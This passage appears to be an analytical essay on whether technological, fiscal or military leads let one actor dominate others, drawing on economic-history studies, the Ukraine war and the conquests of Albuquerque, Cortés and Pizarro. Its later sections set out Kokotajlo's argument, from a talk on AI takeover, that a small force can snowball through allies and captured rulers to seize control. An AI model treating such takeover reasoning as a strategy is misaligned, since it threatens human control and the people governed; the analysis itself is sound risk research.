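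The leading civilisations changed places more often. China scored 0.90 in 1000 BC and Western Europe 0.65, though the scores for that date rest on very basic questions, such as whether people had pottery or draft animals. By 1500 Western Europe was slightly ahead, at 0.94 to China's 0.88. Gunpowder, a Chinese invention, had by then spread across Western Europe and most of the Arab world. Societies that traded and fought with each other could not keep even a weapon they had invented to themselves. The peoples of the Americas and Oceania, who had no contact with these societies, remained far behind until Europeans arrived.

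### Rival firms

Firms now face competition much sooner than they once did. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major new products in the United States. Around 1900, the first seller had the market to itself for almost 33 years on average, compared with 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute the change mostly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and partly to the growth of markets.

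A pioneer can keep its advantage after a competitor arrives, since the newcomer's product may be worse or more expensive. Franco, Sarkar and colleagues (2009) studied high-technology industries in which one generation of products replaces another, and found that entering early helped pioneers only if they were also technically strong. This makes it harder to tell how much of a successful pioneer's later position comes from having been first.

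Information about a new technology leaks faster than competitors appear. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms in the 1980s and found that rivals usually knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how it worked generally leaked out within about a year.

After a firm learns how a rival's process works, it still has to build on that knowledge. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to estimate how long this takes. The most common delay before one firm cited another's work was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The studies cover different firms and periods, but they suggest that a capable competitor learns the essentials in a year or two and needs a few more years to use them.

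### Races between states

None of the 25 technologies in Comin and Mestieri's data is a weapon. Governments have more reason to guard weapons than manufacturers have to guard tractors, so a military lead could last much longer than these commercial data suggest.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared when different countries acquired nuclear bombs, long-range missiles and the ability to reach space. The United States and the Soviet Union took the first two places in all six races below.

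| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb (test) | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb (test) | US, November 1952 | USSR, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile (long-range test) | USSR, August 1957 | US, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | USSR, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | 1 month |
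| Missile with separately aimed warheads (in service) | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | about 5 years |

The median gap between the superpowers is 12 months, but it depends a good deal on what counts as success. The 12-month figure counts the Soviet device of 1953, which got only part of its energy from fusion, and the first American in space, who did not go into orbit. If we count instead the first full Soviet fusion bomb, in 1955, and the first American orbit, in 1962, the median rises to just over two years. By either count, the second superpower usually followed sooner than a typical commercial imitator, despite the secrecy.

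These cases are far from a random sample. In each, two very large states were working on the same thing at the same time, and both thought it vital not to fall behind. Most countries have never managed any of the six. The list also leaves out technologies that nobody else has matched. Only the United States has landed people on the Moon, which it first did in 1969, but its lead has lasted partly because rivals saw too little military or economic value in ending it. The table shows that a superpower could quickly match an achievement it cared about, at least when it already had a programme of its own.

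### Sudden jumps in performance

A short gap in time can still be dangerous if the technology is far better than what came before. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, searched for such cases in nearly forty historical trends, including bridge spans, explosive power and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It classed jumps as large if they equalled at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. By 2020 it had found ten clear examples. Large jumps are probably rarer than ten in forty suggests, because the group deliberately included trends in which people had suspected a jump.

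Most of the ten jumps did little to increase their owners' power. The George Washington Bridge, opened in 1931, nearly doubled the record bridge span, but it mainly improved travel across the Hudson River. The Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells higher than any man-made object had ever gone and hit Paris from more than 100 kilometres away, but Germany lost the war that same year. A jump brings power only if the improvement matters in a conflict and its owner can produce enough of the new technology before others have it too.

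Nuclear weapons came closest to meeting those conditions. The intercontinental missile was also among the ten, because it could cross the Atlantic much faster than any bomber. But the United States tested one only fifteen months after the Soviet Union did.

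## Do richer states win wars?

Only the United States and the Soviet Union could afford thousands of nuclear missiles, so wealth clearly affects how much a state can do with a new weapon. In wars over the last few centuries, richer states have had an advantage, but it has been far too small and unreliable to let one state dominate all the others. Part of this advantage comes from having more money, and part from being better at raising and using it.

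### Battles in Europe, 1500 to 1800

*State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) compares the tax revenues of the two sides in 374 European battles. Gennaioli and Voth expected money to matter more over time because a series of changes, which some historians call the military revolution, made war much more expensive.

Military costs began to rise with cannon, which spread after 1400 and could destroy in hours a fortress that had once held out for a year. Italian engineers responded with earth ramparts faced with brick, which could withstand cannon fire but cost enormous sums. Wars also became longer, because an army that had won a battle still had to besiege one stronghold after another. Soldiers needed training to use firearms, so states began to keep standing armies and drill them all year. After 1650 they built permanent navies as well. In the eighteenth century,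 even a smaller English warship cost more than the entire capital of the largest industrial companies. Governments regularly devoted 80% or more of their spending to the military.

To pay for all this, the major European powers raised their combined revenue from 214 tons of silver a year in 1500 to 4,400 tons in 1780, though very unevenly. England's taxes per person rose from 1.5 days of a town worker's wages to 15.5 days, while the Ottoman Empire's fell slightly. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 but only a twentieth of England's in 1780, and by the end of the century its neighbours had divided all its land among themselves.

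Between 1500 and 1650, the richer side won less than half of the time, and a bigger advantage in revenue did not help it. After 1650 the richer side won more often, and the more so the richer it was, until its chance of victory was up to three times that of the poorer side. (Gennaioli and Voth count a draw as a failure to win, so the early result does not mean that the poorer side usually won.)

They also estimated the effect of revenue while allowing for the two sides' populations. Over the whole period, an increase of one standard deviation in relative revenue raised the richer side's chance of winning a battle from 0.545 to 0.628, a useful but not overwhelming advantage. A larger population had no clear effect, which suggests that people helped a ruler win only if the ruler could tax them.

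The evidence that money became more important after 1650 is weaker than it looks. Only 257 battles had all the necessary data, and the separate estimates use just 38 battles before 1650 and 215 after. The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 in the early period and 0.62 in the later one. Judging by the reported significance levels, the standard errors are about 0.39 and 0.33. The difference between the periods is therefore 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.5, so we can't tell from these estimates whether the effect grew, shrank or stayed the same. Gennaioli and Voth call the later estimate highly significant, but it is significant only at the 10% level, the loosest that economists normally use. The simple comparison of how often the richer side won shows a much clearer change, but it doesn't adjust for allies or anything else.

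Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because victory brought in revenue. By Gennaioli and Voth's count, the 42 main European peace settlements between 1500 and 1780 transferred territory equal to 14% of the earth's land surface, much of it overseas. Prussia conquered Silesia from Austria in 1740 and more than doubled the taxes collected there. In the Seven Years War, Frederick the Great of Prussia took enough money from occupied lands to cover a third to a half of the war's cost.

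A lead in revenue could therefore compound through conquest, yet no state conquered the continent in these three centuries. In Gennaioli and Voth's theory, states with few internal divisions responded to the rising cost of war by taxing more, while divided states stopped competing. Their data loosely fit this theory. Taxes relative to wages were more likely to fall after 1650 than before, especially in divided states. Competition weakened or eliminated some powers, but the remaining ones grew stronger together.

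### Getting more money from the same economy

Two equally rich states may differ greatly in how much they can spend on a war. Cox and Dincecco, in *The Budgetary Origins of Fiscal Military Prowess*, attribute much of the difference in Europe to credible budgets, which had the force of law, expired after a fixed term (usually a year) and could be audited by parliament. Before this reform, a budget was at most a ruler's private plan. Once parliaments could check where the money went, they were more willing to approve taxes, and investors were more willing to lend.

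Cox and Dincecco studied ten European states over more than 250 years, up to the First World War. They found that a credible budget was associated with a 36–44% increase in spending per person in wartime, relative to peacetime. Excluding draws, coalitions with such budgets won 79% of their wars against opponents without them, and 73% of those fought in Europe. After allowing for each side's soldiers and weapons, they found that a budgetary advantage raised a coalition's chance of winning from 50% to nearly 80%. Giving more people the vote had no similar effect.

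Ten states are a small sample, and those that reformed early may have had other strengths. Cox and Dincecco checked several, including economic development and the quality of the ruling dynasty, and no single country accounts for the result. The result suggests that changing how a state manages its money can help it greatly in war, even if its economy stays the same size.

Even so, an 80% chance of winning each war would be a poor basis for world domination. If the outcomes were independent, a state that had to win five such wars in a row would succeed only about a third of the time. Conquests might improve its odds in later wars, but they would also give its remaining enemies a reason to join forces.

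The first states to adopt regular budgets did not keep their advantage. From the late nineteenth century, several autocracies introduced regular budgets too, because they could not otherwise compete.

### Do richer armies fight better?

Wealth might also make each soldier more effective. *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (Beckley, 2010) tested this with twentieth-century battles. It measured performance by the loss-exchange ratio, the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. The data came from *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (Biddle and Long), which had concluded that education, Western culture and good relations between soldiers and politicians made armies more effective.

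Beckley repeated their analysis but added the attacker's share of the two sides' combined income per person. In the 223 battles with complete data, this share had a coefficient of −1.89 in predicting the logarithm of the loss-exchange ratio. The share is 0.5 when the attacker is as rich per person as the defender, and 0.75 when it is three times as rich. That difference lowers the logarithm by 0.47 (1.89 × 0.25). If the logarithm is natural, the attacker's losses relative to the defender's fall by nearly 40%.

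Once Beckley accounted for income, schooling and most of the cultural differences no longer predicted military performance. Democracies did worse than their income would suggest. Military spending per soldier had no effect after he controlled for the other factors, so he concludes that a state cannot simply buy an effective army. Poor states can import modern tanks and aircraft, but they often lack the spare parts and technicians to keep them running. They may also be unable to afford the ammunition and the wear on equipment that training requires. The Soviet army, whose T-62 tank engines reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, kept much of its equipment in storage and used it only for special exercises once or twice a year.

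This limits who can copy an early adopter. Germany needed only three years to build its own version of the *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that outclassed all earlier ones. Beckley thinks modern weapons are harder to copy because they depend on satellites, sensors and command centres, which only a developed economy can build and maintain.

His statistical result is weaker than his conclusions suggest. Adding income raised the share of the variation the regression explained from 42% to only 46%. When he measured development by energy consumption or steel production, neither had a significant effect once he also included culture, and two of the cultural differences became significant again. Battles from the world wars and the Arab–Israeli wars also make up a large part of the data.

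A state can also lose far more soldiers than its enemy and still win, as the Soviet Union did against Germany on the Eastern Front in the Second World War. Beckley's 2018 index multiplies output by output per person, so it counts size as well as quality. Beckley found that such net measures predict the results of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years better than gross ones.

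### Britain and China in the First Opium War

Britain's war with China from 1839 to 1842, over the opium trade and access to Chinese ports, shows how much difference the index makes. The table uses Maddison's estimates of output, in 1990 dollars, and the last column gives China's score on Beckley's index as a multiple of Britain's.

| | Output, Britain (billions) | Output, China (billions) | Output per person, Britain | Output per person, China | China's score relative to Britain's |
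|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 36 | 229 | 1,706 | 600 | 2.2 |
| 1850 | 63 | 247 | 2,330 | 600 | 1.0 |
| 1870 | 100 | 190 | 3,190 | 530 | 0.3 |

Britain won the war overwhelmingly, although China's total output was more than six times Britain's in 1820 and still almost four times as large in 1850. On the index, China's lead was about two to one in 1820 and had disappeared by 1850. The index is a better guide than output, but it still puts China slightly ahead at the time of the war. Maddison's figures for China are rough, so the year in which the scores cross is only approximate.

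The way the two countries fought explains much of what the index misses. Britain controlled the sea and could choose where to attack, while China had to defend a very long coast. Britain therefore did not have to face China's whole population or economy. In 1842, steamers helped bring a British fleet up the Yangtze River to Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal. The canal carried grain to Beijing. British troops took Zhenjiang in July, and China signed a peace treaty in August.

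Britain gained Hong Kong, a large payment and the right to trade in five ports. It had beaten the world's largest economy on the other side of the globe, but it did not try to rule China.

### Skill against wealth and equipment

Stephen Biddle, the political scientist who built the battle data with Long, thinks wealth and equipment both get too much credit. His book *Military Power* (2004) divides theories of victory into three groups, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016). One group emphasises numbers and another technology. The third, which Biddle favours, emphasises force employment, meaning the tactics and doctrine with which an army uses its troops and equipment.

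Biddle argues that by 1914, artillery and machine guns had made it suicidal for masses of soldiers to cross open ground. By 1918, armies had learned to survive by spreading out, using cover and moving in small groups while other troops fired to stop the enemy from shooting back. They combined infantry with artillery and later with tanks, and they defended in depth, with reserves behind the front. Biddle calls this combination the modern system. It is hard to learn, and some governments avoid it because it means trusting junior officers to act independently.

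Even much better weapons do limited harm to an army that has mastered the modern system, because it gives them few targets, but an army that hasn't mastered it suffers more with every improvement in range and accuracy. New technology therefore widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies. If Biddle is right, the first state to get a new weapon can expect to crush a badly trained opponent but may gain surprisingly little against a competent one.

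The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, in a review of the book, describes how Biddle tested the theory on three battles that seem to favour explanations based on numbers or technology. In March 1918, German troops broke through British trenches on the Somme after more than three years of deadlock, though weapons had not changed enough to explain the breakthrough. In July 1944, a British attack in Normandy failed to break out despite a large advantage in tanks and aircraft. In 1991, an American-led coalition destroyed much of the Iraqi army with very few losses.

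Analysts who relied on counting equipment did especially badly at predicting the 1991 Gulf War. According to Beckley, the best forecast overestimated American losses by a factor of three, and most were off by more than a factor of ten. Biddle's explanation is that Iraq had plenty of modern weapons but used them badly.

Three battles are too few to settle the question, although Biddle also uses statistics and computer simulations. Skill is also hard to judge before the fighting starts, and anyone who already knows the result can easily find signs that the winner was better trained.

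Beckley agrees that skill matters but thinks it comes mostly from wealth. Rich countries can afford military academies, years of officer training and frequent exercises. He sees poor countries that fight well, such as North Vietnam, as exceptions. Schooling lost its effect in his regression once he included income, but this supports him only slightly, because years of school are a poor measure of tactical skill. The regression leaves more than half of the variation in casualties unexplained. Differences in tactics could account for a good part of it, as could terrain and luck.

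### How well do measures of power predict results?

Biddle complained that the standard measures of capability predict military outcomes no better than coin flips. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that he was nearly right. The measure that most researchers use combines military spending, number of troops, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. The paper tested the capability ratio, which compares one state's score on this measure with another's. The ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

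A new score, made by applying machine learning to the same data, was about ten times better than the old index at predicting outcomes. The old index fixes in advance how much each quantity counts, while machine learning can estimate from past disputes how much each one matters and how they work together.

Material resources therefore help to predict who prevails, and the earlier failure came partly from a bad formula. This doesn't show that resources decide most disputes, since a tenfold improvement in predictive power can still be modest if it started near zero. Most militarised disputes also stop well short of war, and a measure that predicts who backs down in a border incident may not predict who would win a long war.

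### Why rich and well-armed states lose

The Washington Examiner's *Transformation* repeats a story that Harry Summers, who wrote a well-known book on the Vietnam War, used to tell. In 1969, Pentagon analysts supposedly entered all their figures on the United States and North Vietnam into a computer to calculate when America would win, and the result was that it had won in 1964. The United States was vastly richer and better armed, but it withdrew in 1973, and North Vietnam took the South two years later.

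One reason for such defeats is that the richer side often has less at stake. Gartzke (2023), in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, argues that development changes what states fight about. Poor countries can gain a lot by seizing farmland or mines, but rich ones can buy raw materials for less than it costs to conquer them, and their soldiers are too expensive to spend years occupying hostile territory. Rich states therefore fight more often over other countries' policies and governments, frequently far from home, where heavy losses are hard to justify. In three conflict datasets, Gartzke finds that battle deaths fall as development rises, both for the developed states and their opponents.

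He makes an exception for conflicts over something fundamental, such as the two world wars, in which rich states fought with enormous losses. A small country may be able to outlast a distant power that cares little about the result, but a bid to rule the world would be a fundamental conflict because it would threaten the survival of every other government. The resisting states would have every reason to use all they had, and the state making the bid could hardly treat the war as minor.

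Insurgents can also make a rich army's advantages much less useful by avoiding open battles, hiding among civilians and waiting for the occupier to leave. The United States and its allies drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan within a few months in 2001, but the Taliban took the country back in 2021 as American troops withdrew. A technology that helps destroy an army may do little to help govern a population, unless it also makes policing people cheap.

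Weaker states also get help from outside. The Soviet Union and China armed North Vietnam, and in the 1980s the United States armed the Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army. Comparing only the two sides' economies leaves out this help, which is likely to grow as other countries come to see the stronger side as a threat.

### The war in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its economy was about nine times as large as Ukraine's and its output per person roughly two and a half times as high. That made Russia more than twenty times as powerful on Beckley's index. But it failed to take Kyiv, and the war was still going on in its third year, when Michael Kofman described it in *The Russia-Ukraine War Military Operations and Battlefield Dynamics*.

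The early fighting fits Biddle's theory well. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, Russian forces advanced quickly in the north, where Ukraine had too few defenders, and in the south, where its defences were shallow and unprepared. But they moved in columns along the roads without proper support and outran their supplies, so they lost heavily and became vulnerable to counterattack. Both the breakthroughs and the stalemates involved tanks, so the presence of tanks explains neither. Kofman also notes that observers had not expected Russia to use its forces as it did in the opening phase, or to forgo an air campaign to win control of the sky.

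The number of soldiers also mattered, as did money and equipment from abroad. Ukraine called up a mass of reservists, few of whom had precision weapons. The countries supporting it have a combined economy many times the size of Russia's, though they gave only a small part of it and did not send their armies to fight a nuclear power. The war is therefore good evidence that comparing the wealth of only the two countries at war can be very misleading, and it does little to show that wealth is unimportant in general.

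New weapons did not give either side a quick victory in Ukraine. Biddle (2023), in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, judged the changes in warfare to be more evolutionary than revolutionary. According to a summary of his longer article by SIWPS, an institute at Columbia University, both armies adapted their methods in ways that greatly reduced the effect of new equipment, and the results often resembled those of the world wars. Biddle was writing after about eighteen months of fighting, and both sides have used far more attack drones since, so his judgement applies best to that first period. Both sides also had drones, so the war is a poor test of what one side could do with a weapon that its opponent lacked.

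### Wars that never took place

All of these studies share a problem that more data on battles would not solve. Governments decide whether to fight based partly on who they think will win. If a weak state gives in to a threat, the strong state wins without a battle, so its win is missing from the data.

Suppose a rich state has ten disputes with poorer neighbours. In six, the neighbour gives way at once. The other four lead to wars, and the rich state wins two. It gets what it wants in eight of the ten disputes, but someone who looked only at the wars would see a 50% win rate and conclude that its wealth gave it no advantage.

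Gennaioli and Voth include the choice to fight in their theory. In the model, the winner of a war takes both sides' future revenue, but the war destroys part of it. A ruler attacks if

*p* × *s* × (*R*₁ + *R*₂) ≥ *R*₁,

where *p* is the ruler's chance of winning, *s* is the share of revenue that survives the war, *R*₁ is the ruler's own revenue and *R*₂ is the opponent's. Suppose that one ruler has a revenue of 2 and the other has 1, and that war destroys a tenth of the total, leaving 2.7. The richer ruler gains from attacking only if its chance of winning is at least 74% (2 ÷ 2.7). The poorer one needs a chance of only 37% (1 ÷ 2.7), because it has less to lose and more to take.

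The poorer ruler attacks if money hardly affects the result, and the richer ruler attacks if money nearly guarantees victory. In this example, neither attacks when the richer side's chance of winning is between 63% and 74%. Military technology therefore affects which kinds of war appear in the records. A change in how often richer states win could come partly from a change in who starts wars, not only from a change in how much money helps in battle.

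The bias can run in either direction. The records understate how much wealth helps if poor states fight only when they have some hidden strength, such as a secret ally or unusually determined troops, and overstate it if rich states pick only wars they expect to win. Cox and Dincecco think governments answerable to parliaments became more careful about which wars to enter, and autocracies without budgets became less willing to fight those governments, so both effects may be present in their data.

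Researchers can't easily correct for this because, as *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports, they still don't agree on whether disputes are more likely between equal or unequal powers.

The problem is most serious for the largest advantages. A state that could certainly defeat all its rivals might never need to fight them, so databases would contain few of its battles. The estimates above come from wars in which both sides usually thought fighting was better than giving in. They are a reasonable guide to how much a moderate advantage in wealth helps, but a much weaker guide to the effect of an advantage so large that nobody would dare to resist it.

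## Small forces that defeated large states, 1500 to 1550

Attacks on empires by a few hundred soldiers have been rare, so statistics on past wars are little help in judging what such a force could do. Three of the most famous attacks began within thirty years of each other. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several major Indian Ocean ports for Portugal, Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire in Mexico, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in Peru.

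In 2020, Kokotajlo used these conquests to challenge a common view that an actor needs more power than everyone else combined to take over the world. On that view, a small group would have to start with almost god-like technology or outgrow the rest of the world first. Christiano's estimate of how productive a small team would have to become rests on the same reasoning. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors had better technology and strategy than their enemies, but not much better, and only a minute share of the world's resources. If he is right, an actor could take control of the world while still less powerful than everyone else combined. He calls the cases suggestive and admits that he is not a historian.

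### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Portuguese ships first reached India in 1498. In 1506, Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to shut everyone else out of the Indian Ocean's trade by capturing the ports that controlled it. He took Goa, on India's west coast, in 1510; Malacca, on the sea route to China, in 1511; and Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and often local allies too. In several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did.

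The Portuguese were strongest at sea. Most merchant ships in the region carried no cannon, and no major navy had been able to control the sea lanes since China withdrew its fleet early in the fifteenth century, according to Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce*. Portuguese ships could fire heavy guns from their sides, which helped them beat an Egyptian fleet off the Indian port of Diu in 1509.

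The Portuguese had less of an advantage on land than at sea (de Jesus 2021, *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*). In 1512, troops of the Sultan of Bijapur held a fort near Goa, and gunfire from Albuquerque's ships did it little harm. He had to land pikemen and arquebusiers (soldiers with early handheld guns), trained to fight together in formations that veterans had learned in the Italian Wars. They drove the defenders back, and the fort surrendered.

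Some of the numbers in these stories are unreliable. Portuguese chroniclers wrote that in 1504 as few as 100 of their countrymen defended Cochin, in southern India, against 80,000 men. De Jesus estimates that there were about 130 Portuguese and at most 5,000 attackers. By that estimate, the attackers outnumbered the Portuguese by less than 40 to 1, rather than 800 to 1, and the Portuguese also had Cochin's small army on their side.

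In 1513 Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, so Asian merchants kept their route to Egypt and the Mediterranean. Kokotajlo's claim that Albuquerque had completed his plan by then is too generous. From the 1530s, the sultanate of Aceh in Sumatra used Ottoman weapons to fight the Portuguese and revived its own pepper trade. Portugal gained a strong position in Indian Ocean trade but never monopolized it.

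### Cortés in Mexico

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztecs ruled several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000. On his way there, Cortés fought some local peoples and made allies of others, who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the city. Cortés then took Moctezuma hostage and governed through him for several months.

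Cortés had no permission for any of this, and in 1520 the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men to guard the emperor, marched to the coast, defeated the new arrivals in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. By the time he returned, the capital was rising against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died, and Cortés's men fought their way out by night with heavy losses.

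The Spaniards found shelter in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, and from there Cortés organised a general uprising. When he began the final siege of Tenochtitlan in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. These ranges are too wide to tell which side was larger, but Spaniards made up at most just over 1% of the besiegers. The city fell that August. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

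### Pizarro in Peru

Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men and 67 horses. The empire was larger than the Aztecs' but had suffered a devastating epidemic and a civil war, in which the emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother. Atahualpa agreed to meet because Pizarro promised he came in peace. Pizarro's men ambushed him, killed his attendants and took him prisoner. The rest of Atahualpa's army stayed back, perhaps because attacking would have risked his life.

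Pizarro captured the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, in one afternoon and for months gave the Incas orders through him. He then had Atahualpa killed, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. The Spaniards ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, until he escaped and rebelled. Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and his followers gradually lost heart. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and did not complete their conquest until 1572, forty years after Atahualpa's capture.

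### How could so few defeat so many?

Kokotajlo agrees that technology mattered, since steel, horses and gunpowder were all new to the Aztecs and Incas, but he doubts that it was enough. Arquebuses took about two minutes to reload, so the Spaniards mostly fought with swords. Many of them gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' padded cotton, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. They were nearly annihilated several times. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better than he did.

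He attributes the rest to strategic and diplomatic skill, which he thinks came from experience. The Portuguese had spent decades seizing ports and building forts around Africa. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés's capture of an emperor. The peoples they attacked had never dealt with such invaders and often misjudged them.

The idea that the conquerors judged their opponents well is plausible but hard to test, because the main evidence for it is that they won. The same difficulty affects Biddle's claims about tactical skill. The conquerors also made some very poor decisions. While Cortés was away at the coast, for example, the men he had left in Tenochtitlan provoked the uprising that nearly destroyed his army.

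In a talk later in 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo explained more clearly how a small force can grow. He described conquest as persuading people to obey. A commander wins a small fight, gains allies, and uses them to win a larger one, so he never has to face all his enemies at once. If each success doubles his army, 500 soldiers become 128,000 after eight successes.

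The process works only if a conquest supplies more soldiers than it ties down, and one reader of the published talk doubted that it usually does. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés sent armies of Indigenous troops against neighbouring states immediately after defeating the Aztecs. Controlling Mexico also took fewer resources than it might seem, because the Spaniards initially left local rulers in place and used the existing system to collect tribute. Another reader compared conquest to an epidemic, suggesting that once an invader's advantage passes a certain threshold, the extent of the conquest depends less on the size of the advantage than on how many people there are to conquer.

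No empire has spread across the entire world. Kokotajlo argues that this is because growth gets harder with size. As an empire expands, messages take longer to arrive, its people speak more languages, and they feel less need to stick together once their remaining enemies are weak and far away.

### Allies and captured rulers

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall gives the allies a larger part. He stresses that Indigenous and Black fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors. Indigenous people saw the war as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role.

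In Restall's account, two coalitions of roughly similar size fought at the siege of Tenochtitlan, so the siege does not show that a small, poor force can defeat a large state. Nearly all of Cortés's strength came from allies who wanted the Aztecs gone. The old view that a conqueror must be stronger than the opposition may therefore be close to correct for the decisive battle, and mistaken only in assuming that the strength must be the conqueror's own.

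The Spaniards ended up in charge, even though the Tlaxcalans supplied far more of the soldiers. Kokotajlo asks why, and thinks diplomatic skill is only part of the answer. Reinforcements probably mattered too, since more Spaniards kept arriving by sea while Tlaxcala had no outside help to call on. The conquistadors fought mostly without support from home, but Kokotajlo accepts that their claim to speak for a powerful king may have been essential to getting audiences with the emperors.

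Seizing the ruler helped in both empires because so many people took orders from one man. With him captive, nobody organised a full attack on the invaders for months. But in Mexico this had stopped working by the summer of 1520, and Cortés had to retake the country by force. It worked better in Peru, partly because the civil war had left rival factions willing to deal with Pizarro.

### Disease

Many readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that he had overlooked the main cause, disease. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases that Europeans brought. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* lists smallpox among the causes of the Aztec collapse. In a passage reproduced on the blog Far Outliers (2012), Restall attributes most of the outcome to disease, divisions among the Indigenous peoples and Spanish steel. He thinks the expeditions would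 very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing.

Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached central Mexico only in 1520, apparently with the force sent to arrest Cortés. By then Cortés had entered the capital and ruled it through the emperor. The epidemic also struck Cortés's allies, and the Aztecs still put up an enormous defence in 1521. Kokotajlo suspects that disease helped the Spaniards mostly by spreading chaos they could exploit.

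The smallpox epidemic struck between Cortés's expulsion from Tenochtitlan and his return. This timing is a good argument that the empire was not already dying when he first arrived, but it does less to show that he would have won without the epidemic. Smallpox also killed Moctezuma's successor after less than three months in power, just when the Aztecs most needed to hold their alliances together.

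An epidemic can weaken a state by more than the share of people it kills. Suppose an empire has 1,000 soldiers for every invader and disease kills 90% of the soldiers. The invaders are still outnumbered a hundred to one, so the deaths alone would leave most of their success unexplained. But the empire may also have lost its commanders, its harvest and its subjects' trust, so its power could fall by far more than 90%.

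Disease probably mattered most after the fighting. Repeated epidemics reduced the Indigenous population, including the allies who might otherwise have turned on the Spaniards, while settlers continued to arrive. That would help explain how a small group could keep what it had won.

### Ports and empires in Asia

Kokotajlo's strongest reply to the disease explanation is that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. The Portuguese had no immunity that the people of India or Malacca lacked, and their enemies also had steel and gunpowder.

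Albuquerque also conquered much less. He wanted ports that ships could supply and defend, and he never tried to overthrow the large states inland. Malacca was the capital of a sultanate with many more soldiers than he had, so taking it was remarkable, but it was a far smaller feat than conquering an empire. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, argue that 168 men with 67 horses could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire, which came to rule most of India. In their view, even a slight military advantage was decisive against societies cut off from the rest of the world's technology, but Asian states were not cut off.

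In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europe's overseas expeditions lacked the new tactics and large armies that had changed war in Europe. He attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies, and above all to Europeans' deference to states too strong to fight. According to *Empires of the Weak*, a review of his book in the Asian Review of Books, Europeans outside the Americas held at best some coastal ports until well into the eighteenth century, often because the local ruler tolerated them.

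Sharman's argument fits mainland Asia well, though he undervalues Portuguese sea power. Rulers who cared mainly about land could leave the coast to foreigners without losing much, but merchants who had traded freely now faced warships they could not match.

Whatever advantage the Portuguese had on land soon shrank. By 1546, smugglers had supplied the small kingdoms around Cochin with more than 130 cannon bearing the Portuguese royal coat of arms. In 1548, a Portuguese official complained to his king that "the entire world is full of firearms". In 1547, a Portuguese governor landed 1,800 men near Broach to fight about 5,000 soldiers of the Sultan of Gujarat. The sultan's troops fell back to lure them inland. The governor recognised the trap and returned to his boats. The sultan understood the danger of fighting near the river and did not follow.

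Babur's invasion of northern India is a better parallel to Cortés's conquest. In 1526, Babur, a central Asian prince, attacked the Sultan of Delhi, Ibrahim Lodi, who had war elephants, knew the ground and was far richer. Babur placed cannon and men with handheld guns behind a line of carts tied together, a method the Ottomans had used twelve years earlier. He won by noon, Ibrahim died in the battle, and Babur founded the Mughal Empire. Subrahmanyam and Parker think his archers and cavalry mattered more than the guns. Babur wrote that Ibrahim could have hired enough extra troops to win but was too miserly to do so.

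Babur's victory supports Kokotajlo's claim that a poorer and smaller force can topple a large state, and Babur had no help from an epidemic or an ocean-going fleet. But firearms became common in northern Indian armies within about ten years. The Afghan commander Sher Shah, who also used them, then drove Babur's son into exile in Iran.

### Attempts that failed

Anyone who cites three spectacular victories has to show that they were not just the lucky ones among many attempts. Kokotajlo argues that they were too close together to be luck. The two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca, both fell to Spaniards. When asked at his talk about failed conquistadors, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He thought there had probably been failures in India too.

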